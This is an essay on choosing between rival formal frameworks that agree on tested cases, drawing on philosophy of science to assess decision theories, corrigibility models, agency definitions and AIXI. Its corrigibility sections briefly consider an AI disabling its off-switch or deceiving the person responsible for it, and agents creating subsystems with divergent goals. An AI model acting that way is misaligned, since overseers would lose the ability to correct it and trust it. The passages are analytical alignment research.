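# Choosing among rival formal frameworks that agree on every tested case, with applications to AI alignment

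## What it means for several frameworks to fit every tested case

Theory choice is the problem of deciding which theory to accept when several competing ones fit the evidence. Philosophers of science have studied it mainly in physics, biology and medicine. It also arises in AI alignment, which aims to get AI systems to do what the people responsible for them intend. Alignment researchers have proposed formal accounts of how an agent should choose, what it takes for a system to accept correction, and what makes something an agent. In each area, several accounts agree on every case anyone can check but differ on others. These differences matter because future AI systems may face situations quite unlike the simple ones on which people have compared the accounts.

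People choosing among frameworks that fit every tested case usually compare how much each one covers, how little it assumes, and how many separate facts it derives from one source. Whether these are good reasons to prefer a framework depends on the kind of agreement between the frameworks.

### Frameworks, cases and verdicts

A framework is a set of formal definitions and rules that takes a case and returns an answer, called a verdict. A case is a described situation to which someone can apply the framework, such as a decision problem or a system whose agency is in question. A tested case is one whose right answer follows from a standard that supporters of all the rival frameworks accept. A framework's range is the set of cases in which its verdicts are right, or wrong by no more than a stated amount.

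A puzzle about cutting a cake illustrates all five terms. What is the largest number of pieces that a given number of flat cuts can produce, if the cuts can be at any angle and the pieces stay in place between cuts? Suppose people have counted the pieces for up to three cuts and proposed two rules for calculating the maximum.

| Number of cuts (n) | Doubling rule: 2ⁿ | Cubic rule: (n³ + 5n + 6)/6 | Tested? |
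|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | Yes |
| 4 | 16 | 15 | No |

The right answer for four cuts is 15, because the fourth cut can pass through at most seven of the eight existing pieces. The doubling rule therefore holds only up to three cuts, or up to four if an error of one piece is tolerable. At five cuts the rule gives 32, but the correct number is 26. The four tested rows contain no sign of this failure, and someone with only those rows might well prefer the doubling rule because it is shorter.

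### Three families of rivals

Decision theories are rules for choosing among acts when the outcome is uncertain. An agent following causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value, which is the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. An agent following evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act with the highest expected value when the act itself is treated as evidence about the outcome. An agent following functional decision theory (FDT) chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. An agent deciding whether to carry an umbrella would make the same choice under all three theories.

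The best-known case on which they disagree is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A predictor with an excellent record of forecasting people's choices sets out two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. The predictor has already forecast your choice, and it put the million in the opaque box only if it expected you to take that box alone. You know all this, and nobody can change the contents now. You should take both boxes according to CDT, but only the opaque box according to EDT and FDT.

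Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept or assist correction and shutdown by the people responsible for it. The simplest case has one system, one person and one off-switch. Some models of corrigibility adjust the system's rewards so that it gains nothing by preventing or causing shutdown. Others make the system uncertain about what the person wants, so that when the person reaches for the switch, the system learns something about which actions to avoid.

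Definitions of agency are meant to distinguish things that pursue goals from things that do not. One approach measures how much better an observer can predict a system's behaviour by attributing a goal to it. Another tests whether the system would have behaved differently if its actions had had different effects. Both approaches count a chess program as an agent and exclude a rock, but thermostats, companies and language models are harder to classify.

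### One theory, or two?

Two frameworks that agree on every tested case may be one theory in two notations, different theories that a feasible test could separate, or different theories that no possible evidence could separate. It is worth finding out which before arguing over their merits, because two notations for the same theory differ only in convenience, and a feasible test is usually better than an argument.

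We can check whether two frameworks differ only in notation by asking whether each can be translated into the other without loss. *Theoretical Equivalence in Physics* (Weatherall, 2018) traces this idea to proposals that the philosophers Clark Glymour and W. V. O. Quine made in the 1970s. Glymour's version, definitional equivalence, applies to theories written in first-order logic, a standard formal language. Two theories are equivalent in this sense if we can extend each one with definitions of the other's terms, using only its own vocabulary, so that the two extended theories have exactly the same theorems. Similarly, the cubic rule for the cake is equivalent to 1 + n + n(n−1)/2 + n(n−1)(n−2)/6 because algebra turns either formula into the other, but it can't turn the doubling rule into either of them.

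Physics has examples of frameworks that translate into each other without loss and of frameworks that don't. Norton (2003) repeats Quine's observation that swapping the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout modern science would produce no new theory. Matrix mechanics and wave mechanics, two early forms of quantum theory, also convert into each other with all their structure intact. Hendrik Lorentz's ether theory and Einstein's special relativity have the same observable consequences, but Lorentz's theory includes a state of absolute rest that is lost in translation because nothing in Einstein's theory corresponds to it.

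To check whether two alignment frameworks are equivalent, we can translate the ingredients of each (its acts, probabilities, goals and so on) into the terms of the other and see whether the verdicts stay the same in every case that either framework can describe, tested or not. Causal decision theory and evidential decision theory fail this check on Newcomb's problem, where the first recommends taking both boxes and the second recommends taking only one.

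Passing and failing results both need some care. In *Underdetermination and the Problem of Identical Rivals*, Magnus objects that Quine's version of the test, which allows any systematic reinterpretation of a theory's predicates, mishandles important cases. Theories that pass the test today can also fail it later. Alai gives the example of the Ptolemaic and Copernican systems, which were intertranslatable while astronomers considered only their geometry but yielded different predictions once people attached physical causes to the motions. Two models of corrigibility could likewise be interchangeable for one machine with one switch, but quite different once somebody extends them to a machine that builds other machines.

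Two theories need not be serious rivals just because a translation between them fails. Norton argues that if a short argument can prove that two theories have the same observable consequences, their structures must be so alike that they may well be one theory, and anything left over after translation is probably superfluous. *The Identical Rivals Response to Underdetermination* (Frost-Arnold and Magnus, 2010) discusses this move as the "identical rivals response". Nobody has to accept it, and Lorentz kept defending his ether long after 1905. But someone who wants only verdicts can ignore extra structure that never changes a verdict.

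### The argument from underdetermination

Underdetermination occurs when the available evidence fits two or more incompatible theories equally well. Some philosophers hold that all of science is permanently underdetermined. Tulodziecki's *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues* lays out their argument in two premises. The first is that every theory has a logically incompatible rival with exactly the same observable consequences. The second is that only observable evidence counts as a reason to believe one theory over another. If both premises are true, neither evidence nor anything else can give us a reason to believe one theory over all its rivals.

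Support for the first premise comes partly from the physicist Pierre Duhem, who pointed out that a theory yields predictions only in combination with background assumptions, so when a prediction fails, a supporter can keep the theory and change an assumption. In the nineteenth century Léon Foucault showed that light travels more slowly in water than in air, as the wave theory of light implied and the particle theory denied. Duhem thought that physicists could still have built a particle theory to fit the result. Other philosophers construct a rival to any theory by supposing that the world behaves as the theory describes when someone is looking and differently when nobody is. Tulodziecki notes that this method guarantees a rival for every theory but casts doubt on all knowledge alike, including the knowledge that there is a table in the next room. Rivals that would trouble a working scientist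 are hard to find, and no argument guarantees that they exist.

A few ties between real theories seem to be permanent. Newton's physics gives the same predictions whether the universe as a whole is at rest or drifting at a constant speed. For the rest, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* reports Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin's 1991 argument that a tie holds only relative to the instruments and background knowledge of its day. They also argued that two theories with identical consequences can differ in support, for instance because only one follows from a broader theory with independent evidence.

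The historical record mostly supports this reply. Norton, in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, observes that mature sciences do not have many equally good competing theories, as they would if the underdetermination argument were sound. He explains that established facts support inferences to further facts, so a theory's small lead can grow. For example, in the 1890s J. J. Thomson held that cathode rays were streams of charged particles, while Philipp Lenard held that they were waves in the ether. Thomson's experiments showed the rays bending in electric and magnetic fields just as charged particles would. Lenard could only speculate that the magnet had somehow disturbed the ether, and each further result made his position harder to defend.

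The philosopher Kyle Stanford accepts that most ties between theories are temporary but worries that new ones keep replacing them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that scientists have repeatedly settled on the best theory they could think of when there was an equally well-supported one that no one had thought of yet. Newton's mechanics was once an unimagined rival to Descartes's, as relativity later was to Newton's. Alai replies that science now has far more data, instruments and researchers, so fewer reasonable alternatives can remain unimagined than in the past.

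Neither Norton's reassurance nor Alai's applies easily to alignment. Norton limits his claim to mature sciences with extensive evidence and does not expect the same uniqueness in developing ones. The study of corrigibility is young and has few tested cases. The current ties between its frameworks may well be temporary, but somebody may have to act on one of the frameworks before the ties are resolved.

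### Theoretical virtues and the cholera dispute

If several theories fit the evidence equally well, other qualities, which philosophers call theoretical virtues, may help us choose between them. Kuhn's *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* gives the standard list: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness (the power to lead to new findings). *Systematizing the theoretical virtues* (Keas 2017) counts twelve, and distinguishes simplicity from unification, which people often confuse. A simpler theory explains the same facts as its rivals with less theoretical content, while a more unifying theory explains more kinds of facts with the same amount.

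Tulodziecki disputes the assumption, shared by many philosophers, that underdetermination largely goes away if the theoretical virtues are signs of truth. Serious rivals nearly always have some virtues each, in different degrees, and nobody has a principled way to weigh, say, a gain in scope against a loss in simplicity. It is also easy for a theory to have some virtue, since even the theory that fairies cause everything is simple and unifies a great deal.

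Her main historical case is the dispute over cholera in mid-nineteenth-century Britain. According to the miasma theory, rotting matter gave off vapours that people inhaled and that set off a kind of decomposition in the blood. The physician John Snow held that people swallowed the cause of the disease in contaminated water. He could explain why miners, who worked far from any source of miasma but ate underground with unwashed hands, died in large numbers, and why a brewery in the middle of the Soho outbreak of 1854 had hardly any victims, because it had its own well and the men drank malt liquor. He also correctly predicted that death rates in a district of South London would depend on which of two companies supplied the water. One company drew from a filthy stretch of the Thames and the other from a cleaner stretch upstream.

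The miasma theory did well by the same standards. It explained why cholera was worse in hot weather and in crowded, marshy places, and why quarantines failed, since they could not stop air from spreading. Its supporters correctly predicted how much organic matter chemists would find in the air of different places. The statistician William Farr derived an equation for the decline of cholera deaths with elevation, and the figures matched it closely. No prediction of Snow's was as precise. Farr's law eventually failed. It had worked for a while because cholera was bound to cluster on low ground, where sewage collected near the drinking water.

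The leading experts disagreed about which theory explained more, partly because the two camps were trying to explain different things. Decades of further data and better methods ended the dispute. Farr helped to gather figures on the London epidemic of 1866 that supported Snow, and both he and Snow's critic E. A. Parkes came to accept Snow's theory. Tulodziecki concludes that the virtues sometimes break a tie but seldom do so during a live controversy, because a consensus is usually already forming by the time one theory is clearly ahead on them. She finds them useful for separating serious contenders from contrived ones, provided that they help to answer questions scientists are actually asking, and for suggesting where to look next.

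The cholera dispute shows that a false theory can score well on explanation and novel prediction even when competent people are trying hard, although defenders of the theoretical virtues can fairly reply that one dispute proves little about most cases. Scope and elegance are probably more useful for shortlisting alignment frameworks than for choosing among those shortlisted.

### Evidence for frameworks that do not predict

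Farr and Parkes could change their minds because theories of cholera make predictions about who falls ill. A decision theory makes no such predictions because it is a rule about what an agent ought to do, and an agent that breaks the rule does not refute it. Models of corrigibility are largely proposals about how to build something, and definitions of agency are ways of classifying things. People argue for such frameworks using judgements about cases, theorems about desired properties, and measured performance.

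Judgements about cases test a decision theory much as observations test a scientific one. If a theory implies that an agent should turn down free money offered without conditions, nearly everyone concludes that the theory is wrong. But people acquired their sense of good choices in ordinary life, which contains no near-perfect predictors. A reader of Newcomb's problem may quietly doubt the predictor's record and so answer a different question from the one posed. A committed supporter of CDT may derive the answer from the theory, in which case the judgement gives the theory no further support. Some judgements are also mistaken, so a framework adjusted to match them all risks overfitting.

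Theorems offer more certainty than tests. A researcher might prove that any system built to a given model has no incentive to disable its off-switch. The proof holds for every system that satisfies its assumptions, including systems nobody has built. But the guarantee depends on those assumptions, which might include that the system accurately understands what the switch does, or that it cannot influence the person in charge of the switch. The formal property may also be narrower than its name suggests. A system could leave its switch alone, as the theorem guarantees, and still deceive the person responsible for pressing it.

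Measured performance means building or simulating agents that follow each framework and comparing the results. This can expose failures that no one thought to reason about. But the results depend on which situations the experimenter includes, and a good score over many trials may reflect only that all of them fell inside the framework's range, like the first four rows of the cake table. The scoring method can also favour one side. If Newcomb's problem is run a thousand times with a reliable predictor, agents that take only the opaque box will average close to a million dollars, while those that take both will average little more than a thousand. Supporters of EDT and FDT count this strongly in their favour. Supporters of CDT accept the figures but reject the comparison, because the opaque box was mostly full for the first group and mostly empty for the second. An agent whose opaque box was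 empty would have left with nothing if it had passed up the thousand. Newcomb's problem is still not a tested case, even though the experiment is easy to run and its outcome is not in doubt, because the rival camps do not share a standard for interpreting the result.

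## Breadth of domain as a reason to prefer a framework

When rival camps have no shared standard for a disputed case, supporters of a framework often argue that it should be preferred because it applies more widely than its rivals. They might mean that it is well defined in more cases, that people can compute its verdict in more cases, or that its verdict is right in more cases. A framework can do better than its rivals on one of these measures and worse on another.

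### Domain, computability and range

A framework's domain is the set of cases in which its verdict is well defined. It can be much larger than the framework's range, which is the set of cases in which the verdict is right or nearly right. In the cake puzzle, the doubling rule and the cubic rule differ in range but have the same domain, because anyone can apply either formula to any number of cuts.

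A larger domain can come at the cost of computability. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of a task as a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. The next state depends only on the current state and action, and the agent always knows which state it is in. The value V(s) of being in state s satisfies

V(s) = maxₐ [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)],

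where R(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ comes next, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. If there are finitely many states and actions, we can start from any guess at the values and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9 a hundred passes shrink it more than 30,000-fold.

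A partially observable MDP drops the assumption that the agent knows the state, as when a robot cannot see round a corner. Every MDP is a special case in which the agent's observations reveal the full state, so the partially observable framework has the larger domain. But Cole Wyeth, who works on the theory of intelligent agents, notes in *Action theory is not policy theory is not agent theory* that the general problem is undecidable, which means no algorithm can find the best plan in every case.

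Sometimes it is unclear how far a framework's domain extends. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is well defined for a single choice, but it has two natural extensions to a series of choices, while causal decision theory has only one. An EDT agent can treat only its next action as evidence, or it can treat its whole policy as evidence, meaning its plan for what to do after every possible observation. Where these two extensions disagree, EDT has no settled verdict until someone chooses between them.

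We can usually find a framework's domain by reading its definitions, and we can often prove whether its verdicts are computable. Its range is harder to establish, because outside the tested cases there is no agreed standard for which verdicts are right. So someone who calls a framework more general than its rivals has often shown only that its domain is larger.

### Comparing domains that overlap

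If one domain contains another, as with the two kinds of MDP, it is clear which is broader. Counting cases does not help with domains that merely overlap, since both are usually infinite. The philosopher Karl Popper had this difficulty when comparing theories by the observations they rule out. He could rank two theories if one ruled out everything the other did and more, but in many pairs neither theory does. For example, "all planets move in circles" is more precise than "all heavenly bodies with closed orbits move in ellipses", but it covers fewer bodies, and neither claim follows from the other.

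To compare overlapping domains, we have to decide how much each case matters, and it is natural to base the weights on the task. Suppose two planning frameworks for driverless taxis both work on dry city streets, but one also works on motorways and the other in snow. In a northern town, 60% of journeys might be on dry city streets, 10% on motorways and 30% in snow. The motorway framework covers 70% of these journeys and the snow framework covers 90%. In a southern city where the figures are 60%, 38% and 2%, they cover 98% and 62% respectively.

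The weights should also reflect how much harm a wrong verdict would do. If a mistake in snow does a hundred times as much damage as a mistake elsewhere, the snow framework covers about 87% of the total weight even in the southern city, while the motorway framework covers only about 33%. An AI developer could likewise give a rare case in which a system might disable its off-switch more weight than thousands of routine cases.

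Breadth can mean covering more kinds of system or more changes to one system. Keas illustrates this with free fall. Galileo's account works only near the Earth's surface, while Newton's also works for a fall from any distance and for a hypothetical Earth with a different mass or radius. Newton's physics also covers many other phenomena, such as the tides, which is a separate advantage. People responsible for a particular AI system may care most about changes to that system, such as an increase in its abilities or a fault in its off-switch.

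Unweighted comparisons have another problem when the frameworks are false. Popper proposed that one theory is closer to the truth than another if it has more true consequences without having more false ones, or fewer false ones without having fewer true ones. In 1974 David Miller and Pavel Tichý independently showed that no false theory can be closer to the truth than another by this definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that a false theory with more content than its rival has more true consequences and more false ones. The doubling rule for the cake, for example, is already false at four cuts. Extending it to five adds the true consequence that five cuts can make more than 20 pieces, but also the false one that they can make 32. Popper conceded the point and suggested that such comparisons might have to be relative to the problems of interest, as they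 are when we weight by task.

### Whether breadth is a reason for belief

A broader framework is more useful if its verdicts are right, but its breadth does not make them more likely to be right. The probability that two claims are both true cannot exceed the probability that either one is true:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

A framework cannot be more likely to be right across its whole domain than in the tested cases alone, because the whole domain includes those cases. Popper accepted that theories with more content are less probable, but thought scientists should prefer them anyway because they are easier to test.

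The philosopher Bas van Fraassen, in *Glymour on Evidence and Explanation* (1983), imagines a country whose scientists have separate laws for falling bodies, tides, pendulums, comets and planets. Then someone proposes Newton's theory, which implies all these laws and also how planets move in other solar systems and how tides behave on planets with different moons. If the separate laws together have a probability of 0.9, Newton's theory can have a probability of at most 0.9. Van Fraassen concludes that the extra information a theory gives can be a reason to accept it without being a reason to believe it is true. By acceptance he means believing that the theory is right about everything observable and committing to use its concepts in further research.

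Even acceptance in this sense goes beyond the tested cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many critics object that van Fraassen's reasons for not believing a theory would equally be reasons to doubt its future predictions. He answers that we must believe at least those predictions to get the full benefit of the theory.

The inequality applies only when one theory contains the other, as van Fraassen acknowledges. Real rivals usually contradict each other. McCain and Poston (2024), in *Explanatory Reasoning & Informativeness*, point out that Newton's theory replaced Kepler's laws rather than simply adding to them. Similarly, CDT is not part of EDT, since they give opposite verdicts in Newcomb's problem. Probability theory allows the broader of two such rivals to be more probable.

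McCain and Poston also think that the objection would count against forming any uncertain belief. Suppose your pizza has vanished from the refrigerator, and you conclude that your roommate, who tends to eat pizza in the morning, ate it. Your beliefs are now less likely to be all true than they were before, but adding any other uncertain belief would have the same effect, and that is no reason to stop forming beliefs. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that we should never believe the broader theory. It does not refute van Fraassen's narrower point, because we can still be more confident in part of a framework than in the whole. Physicists, for example, trust effective theories only within a stated range.

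A broader theory can also become more probable by passing tests that its rival never faced. McCain and Poston show how evidence can reverse a ranking when exactly one of two explanations is right. One starts with a probability of 0.3 and the other with 0.7. Two facts then come to light, each of which has a probability of 0.9 on the initially less likely explanation and 0.3 on the other. If the facts are independent given either explanation, Bayes' theorem raises the probability of the less likely one to

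(0.3 × 0.9²) / (0.3 × 0.9² + 0.7 × 0.3²) ≈ 0.79.

We can adapt the example to breadth by supposing that the explanation that started at 0.7 has no bearing on such facts, so each has a 50% chance of being true if that explanation is right. Three successful predictions would then raise the probability of the broader explanation from 0.3 to about 0.71. If its first prediction had failed, its probability would have fallen to about 0.08. A theory that applies to more cases has more opportunities to fail, so it deserves credit if people have looked for failures and found none.

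Huber (2008) recommends judging theories by their plausibility and informativeness together. He argues that this almost surely leads to the most informative of the true theories, provided that the data eventually separate the theories. We lack such data for alignment frameworks that agree on every tested case. A broader framework covers cases that its rivals don't, but those cases are mostly untested, so it has had no more opportunities to fail than its rivals. Its breadth is a good reason to try it on those cases and look for ways to test it there, but gives little reason to believe its verdicts.

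### Wyeth's ladder

Wyeth arranges theories of rational choice on a ladder, according to how much they simplify the relationship between an agent and its environment.

| Type of theory | What it evaluates | What the environment can respond to | General solution, in Wyeth's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action theory | Actions | The agent's actions | Arguably AIXI |
| Policy theory | Policies | The agent's actions and policy | None yet |
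| Agent theory | Physically built agents | Anything about the agent | None |

Action theory, which includes CDT, treats the agent as separate from the rest of the world. It underlies much of economics, finance and reinforcement learning. Policy theory, which includes FDT and some versions of EDT, allows for an environment that can read the agent's policy, as the predictor does in Newcomb's problem. Wyeth knows of no useful application of policy theory in industry, and he suspects that FDT, although right within its domain, improves on CDT in very few realistic cases.

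Agent theory is about what to build, given that the agent will be a physical part of the world. The computer scientist Stuart Russell frames this as finding the program that would perform best on a particular machine. Wyeth doubts that agent theory has a solution as general as those for simpler problems, because the best thing to build depends on the details of the universe and may not even be intelligent. For example, it may be a boat if a flood is coming.

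Theories lower on the ladder assume less, so they apply to more situations, but they are harder to use and not always more realistic. Wyeth finds it odd to assume that an environment can read an agent's policy but not its program, and thinks a theory that assumes this could turn out worse than CDT. He recommends starting with action theory and correcting its assumptions where they fail.

In *coherent care* (2026), the decision theory researcher Abram Demski argues against reconciling CDT and FDT by saying that they answer different questions, one about actions and the other about policies. He defines a decision problem as something that yields a payoff for any decision procedure we put into it, so all the theories can be compared on the same problems. Updateless decision theory (UDT), a relative of FDT, selects the best policy from the standpoint of an agent that has not yet observed anything.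 On his account, UDT yields an optimal procedure for any problem in which the agent's expectations match what actually happens, while CDT and EDT are optimal in fewer problems. But UDT requires a prior, meaning the probabilities that the agent starts from, whereas CDT and EDT need only the agent's beliefs and options at the moment of choice. Demski considers this a real disadvantage of UDT, though a small one for agents that already have a prior.

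### Markov decision processes and AIXI

AIXI, the general solution that Wyeth tentatively credits to action theory, is an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes how the agent sends out an action and the environment returns an observation and a reward. AIXI considers every computer program that could be generating its observations and rewards. It gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so a 10-bit program starts with 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one, and it discards programs that do not fit what has happened so far. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward according to the remaining programs. AIXI is well defined for any environment that a computer could simulate, but no computer can run AIXI, because no algorithm can work out what every program will do.

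Wyeth considers MDPs less elegant than AIXI and much more limited, but probably far more useful in practice so far. Many tasks, such as video games, satisfy the MDP assumptions exactly, and those assumptions allow efficient algorithms. Some of these algorithms work reasonably well even when a task slightly violates the assumptions, as in robotics. However, Wyeth does not expect the same assumptions to lead to general intelligence, and thinks the balance may be shifting toward AIXI as AI systems become more general.

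He proposes three standards for judging whether a theory of intelligence will be useful. The first is robustness, which means arbitrary choices in the definitions should make little difference. For example, changing the number of symbols on the tape of a Turing machine, a standard mathematical model of a computer, does not change what such machines can compute. The second is self-optimisation, which means an agent should be able to learn from experience whatever the theory leaves unspecified. For example, people who start with different probabilities often come to agree as they see more of the same evidence. The third is continuous relaxation, which means the theory should have a smooth version in which small adjustments produce small changes in performance. This matters because nearly all modern machine learning improves systems through such adjustments.

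AIXI's prediction method does well by these standards. AIXI as a whole does less well, because a bad enough choice of programming language can spoil its behaviour and its learning guarantees hold only in restricted classes of environment. Policy theories such as FDT have no known smooth version. Agent theory does worst, since the best agent to build in one kind of universe could be useless in another.

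A theory could meet all of these standards of usefulness and still be wrong in the cases that matter most for safety. Wyeth mostly sets aside the risks of ignoring an agent's place in the world as AI becomes superintelligent. He also admits that his reasoning may be motivated, because he worries that the situation is not winnable if he is wrong. *Embedded Agency* describes the danger that an agent may create powerful subsystems with goals different from its own, perhaps without intending to. AIXI cannot represent this danger because its model puts the agent's own workings outside the environment. The enormous variety of environments that AIXI covers would therefore matter little to a team mainly concerned with such subsystems.

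## Simplicity as a reason to prefer a framework

AIXI halves a program's starting weight for every extra bit of length, so shorter explanations start with more weight. People do something similar when they prefer the simpler of two frameworks that fit the same cases. But they do not always mean the same thing by "simpler", and the best argument for preferring simple theories depends on conditions that alignment frameworks may not meet.

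### Three measures of simplicity

We can measure a framework's simplicity by its description length, which is the number of symbols or bits needed to state it in a given language. We can also count its adjustable parts, which are the numbers or definitions that people can set to fit the cases, or the kinds of thing it assumes, such as causes, probabilities or possible worlds.

A framework can be simple by one measure and complicated by another. The formulas for EDT and CDT are about equally long, since they differ only in which probability they use to weight each outcome. Neither formula contains an adjustable number, but CDT assumes causal relations as well as probabilities. Suppose someone defines an agent as any system whose behaviour becomes at least 20% easier to predict when an observer attributes a goal to it. This definition is short and assumes little, but its author could adjust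 the 20% threshold to include or exclude thermostats, whichever seemed right.

Counting adjustable parameters can mislead. The curve y = a sin(bx + c) has three and a cubic has four, yet if the waves are packed closely enough, the sine curve can pass through points that lie on an ordinary cubic. In *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom*, Timothy Williamson (2023) notes that scientists would find the sine curve a bizarre choice unless they had reason to expect waves. He treats the number of adjustable parameters as a rough sign of how easily a theory could have fitted whatever data turned up, which is harder to define.

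### The Akaike criterion

Norton (2021), in *Simplicity in Model Selection*, explains overfitting with the example of a bus that arrives at 11:58, 12:04 and 12:02 on three successive days. We could conclude that the bus comes at roughly 12:00, or that its arrival times repeat in that three-day cycle. The cycle fits the data perfectly, but only because it includes accidents of traffic in the pattern, so it will probably predict the fourth arrival less accurately.

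In 1974 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike worked out how much to correct for this effect, and in 1994 Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober brought his result to the attention of philosophers of science. The Akaike information criterion gives each model the score

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L,

where k is the number of adjustable parameters and L is the probability of the data when those parameters have their best-fitting values. A lower score is better. An extra parameter therefore has to raise ln L by more than 1 to be worth including.

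Norton illustrates the criterion with 100 coin tosses. One model fixes the chance of heads at ½ and has no adjustable parameters. The other has one adjustable parameter because it sets the chance of heads to the observed proportion.

| Heads in 100 tosses | AIC with the chance fixed at ½ | AIC with an adjustable chance | Preferred model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 138.6 | 140.6 | Fixed |
| 55 | 138.6 | 139.6 | Fixed |
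| 58 | 138.6 | 138.1 | Adjustable |
| 60 | 138.6 | 136.6 | Adjustable |

The adjustable model never fits worse, but the fixed model scores better whenever the number of heads is between 43 and 57. Outside that range, the adjustable model's improvement in fit is too large to attribute to its extra flexibility.

The penalty comes from comparing the estimated chance of heads with the true one. The estimate reflects any accidental surplus of heads or tails in the sample, so it fits that sample better than the true chance does. Over many large samples, this advantage in ln L averages ½. On fresh tosses, the estimate fits worse than the true chance, again by an average of ½. The original fit therefore overstates the fit to new tosses by an average of 1 for each parameter. By convention, Akaike doubled both the fit term and the penalty.

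This reasoning depends on noisy data, because extra parameters fit the noise. The counts in the cake puzzle contain no noise. The doubling rule belongs to the family of formulas a × bⁿ, which has two adjustable parameters, while the cubic rule belongs to a family with four, enough to fit any four points. Someone who counted parameters would choose the doubling rule after three cuts and be wrong at the fourth. Norton thinks Forster and Sober went too far when they extended the lesson to the choice between Copernican and Ptolemaic astronomy, which did not essentially depend on random error.

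The derivation also assumes that the sample is large and that the model contains the true hypothesis. Wayne Myrvold and William Harper found cases in which the criterion selects hypotheses that extrapolate badly. Norton replies that we should expect this whenever the truth lies outside the models being compared. His reply defends the criterion but limits its use in alignment. The criterion corrects for how well a model will perform on more data from the same source, and the untested cases that matter most for safety, such as a system far more capable than any so far, are unlikely to come from the same source as the tested ones.

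### Overfitting to judgements about cases

Williamson's book *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* (2024) argues that philosophers overfit too. Their data are largely judgements about imagined cases, and they often treat one widely shared judgement as enough to refute a theory. Williamson calls this practice error-fragile, a term from Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg, because a single mistaken judgement can lead people to discard a true theory permanently.

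Some judgements about cases are almost certain to be mistaken. Epistemology, the study of knowledge, has accumulated scores of standard cases. If each judgement has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that sixty judgements are all correct is less than 5%. Taking more care won't help much, because philosophers have already thought about many of these cases for decades.

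Williamson (2023), *Heuristics*, mainly questions rules of thumb that nearly everyone uses without noticing. One is that small changes don't matter. If you know that Mary was in London and then took a step, you assume that she is still in London, and you are nearly always right. The same rule makes it seem obvious that losing one hair cannot make anyone bald. But if you apply the rule often enough, it implies that a person with no hair is not bald.

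One of Williamson's examples of overfitting is the search for a definition of knowledge. Philosophers once defined knowledge as justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier described cases in which someone has a justified true belief but, in most people's judgement, does not know. For example, you might read the correct time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Philosophers added conditions to the definition, others found counterexamples to the new versions, and the definitions grew longer without converging. Williamson compares this to adding epicycles to Ptolemaic astronomy.

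Daniel Greco's *Biting Bullets* shows how a patch can stop a theory from explaining anything. Economists and philosophers often model a person's beliefs as the set of possibilities the person has not ruled out. For someone who knows nothing about the roll of a die, there are six possibilities, each with probability 1/6. If they learn that the number is prime, only 2, 3 and 5 remain, each with probability 1/3, and we can work out which bets they should now accept. But the model cannot represent someone who is unsure whether 4 is prime. We can add possibilities in which 4 is prime, and similar ones for the other numbers, but then nothing follows automatically from learning that the number is prime, and the modeller has to enter every change of belief by hand. Greco would rather have a theory that misses some of the data than one that fits all the data without explaining any of it.

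### When a patch is worth its cost

We can calculate when matching more judgements justifies a more complicated framework. Suppose framework A matches 18 of 20 judgements about yes-or-no cases. Framework B consists of A plus exception clauses, and it matches all 20. Each judgement is wrong with probability e, independently of the others. If A is right, two particular judgements are wrong and 18 are right, which has probability e²(1 − e)¹⁸. If B is right, all 20 judgements are right, which has probability (1 − e)²⁰. The second probability is ((1 − e)/e)² times the first, so B's advantage in fit, measured in bits, is

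2 log₂((1 − e)/e).

B gains about 6.3 bits if one judgement in ten is wrong and 13.3 bits if one in a hundred is. If each extra bit halves a framework's starting probability, as it does for programs in AIXI, B is favoured only if its exception clauses add fewer bits than it gains. If the clauses add 10 bits, A is favoured by about 13 to 1 when e = 0.1, and B by nearly 10 to 1 when e = 0.01.

The shortest patch would be a bare list of exceptions. There are 190 ways to pick two cases out of 20, so it takes about 7.6 bits just to identify the pair. That is more than B gains when e = 0.1 and less than it gains when e = 0.01. The two amounts are equal when e is just under 0.07. However, a bare list doesn't cover new cases. A clause that gives a general reason for the exceptions will usually be longer, but people can test it on other cases to which the same reason applies.

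The result depends heavily on e, which is hard to measure without an independent way to find the right answers. Someone who trusts judgements about cases will assume a low rate of error and accept the patch, while a sceptic will assume a high one and reject it. Agreement between rival camps on the tested cases makes a careless slip unlikely, but it offers less protection against an error that everyone is prone to make.

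The calculation also doesn't justify dismissing judgements just because a favourite theory fails to match them. Williamson considers someone who defends the definition of knowledge as justified true belief by blaming people's judgements about Gettier's cases on a faulty rule of thumb. They would have to identify the rule, find independent evidence that people use it, show that it produces these judgements, and explain why the word "know" still refers to justified true belief. Williamson knows of no promising attempt. A supporter of CDT who thinks that most people misjudge Newcomb's problem, or a supporter of EDT who thinks the same about some other case, has a similar amount of work to do.

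### Errors that everyone shares

Statisticians developed the remedy for overfitting to deal with random errors, but errors in judgement may not be random. McIntyre (2026), in *Parsimony and Overfitting*, argues that unreliable philosophical judgements usually result from systematic bias, which preferring simple theories does nothing to correct.

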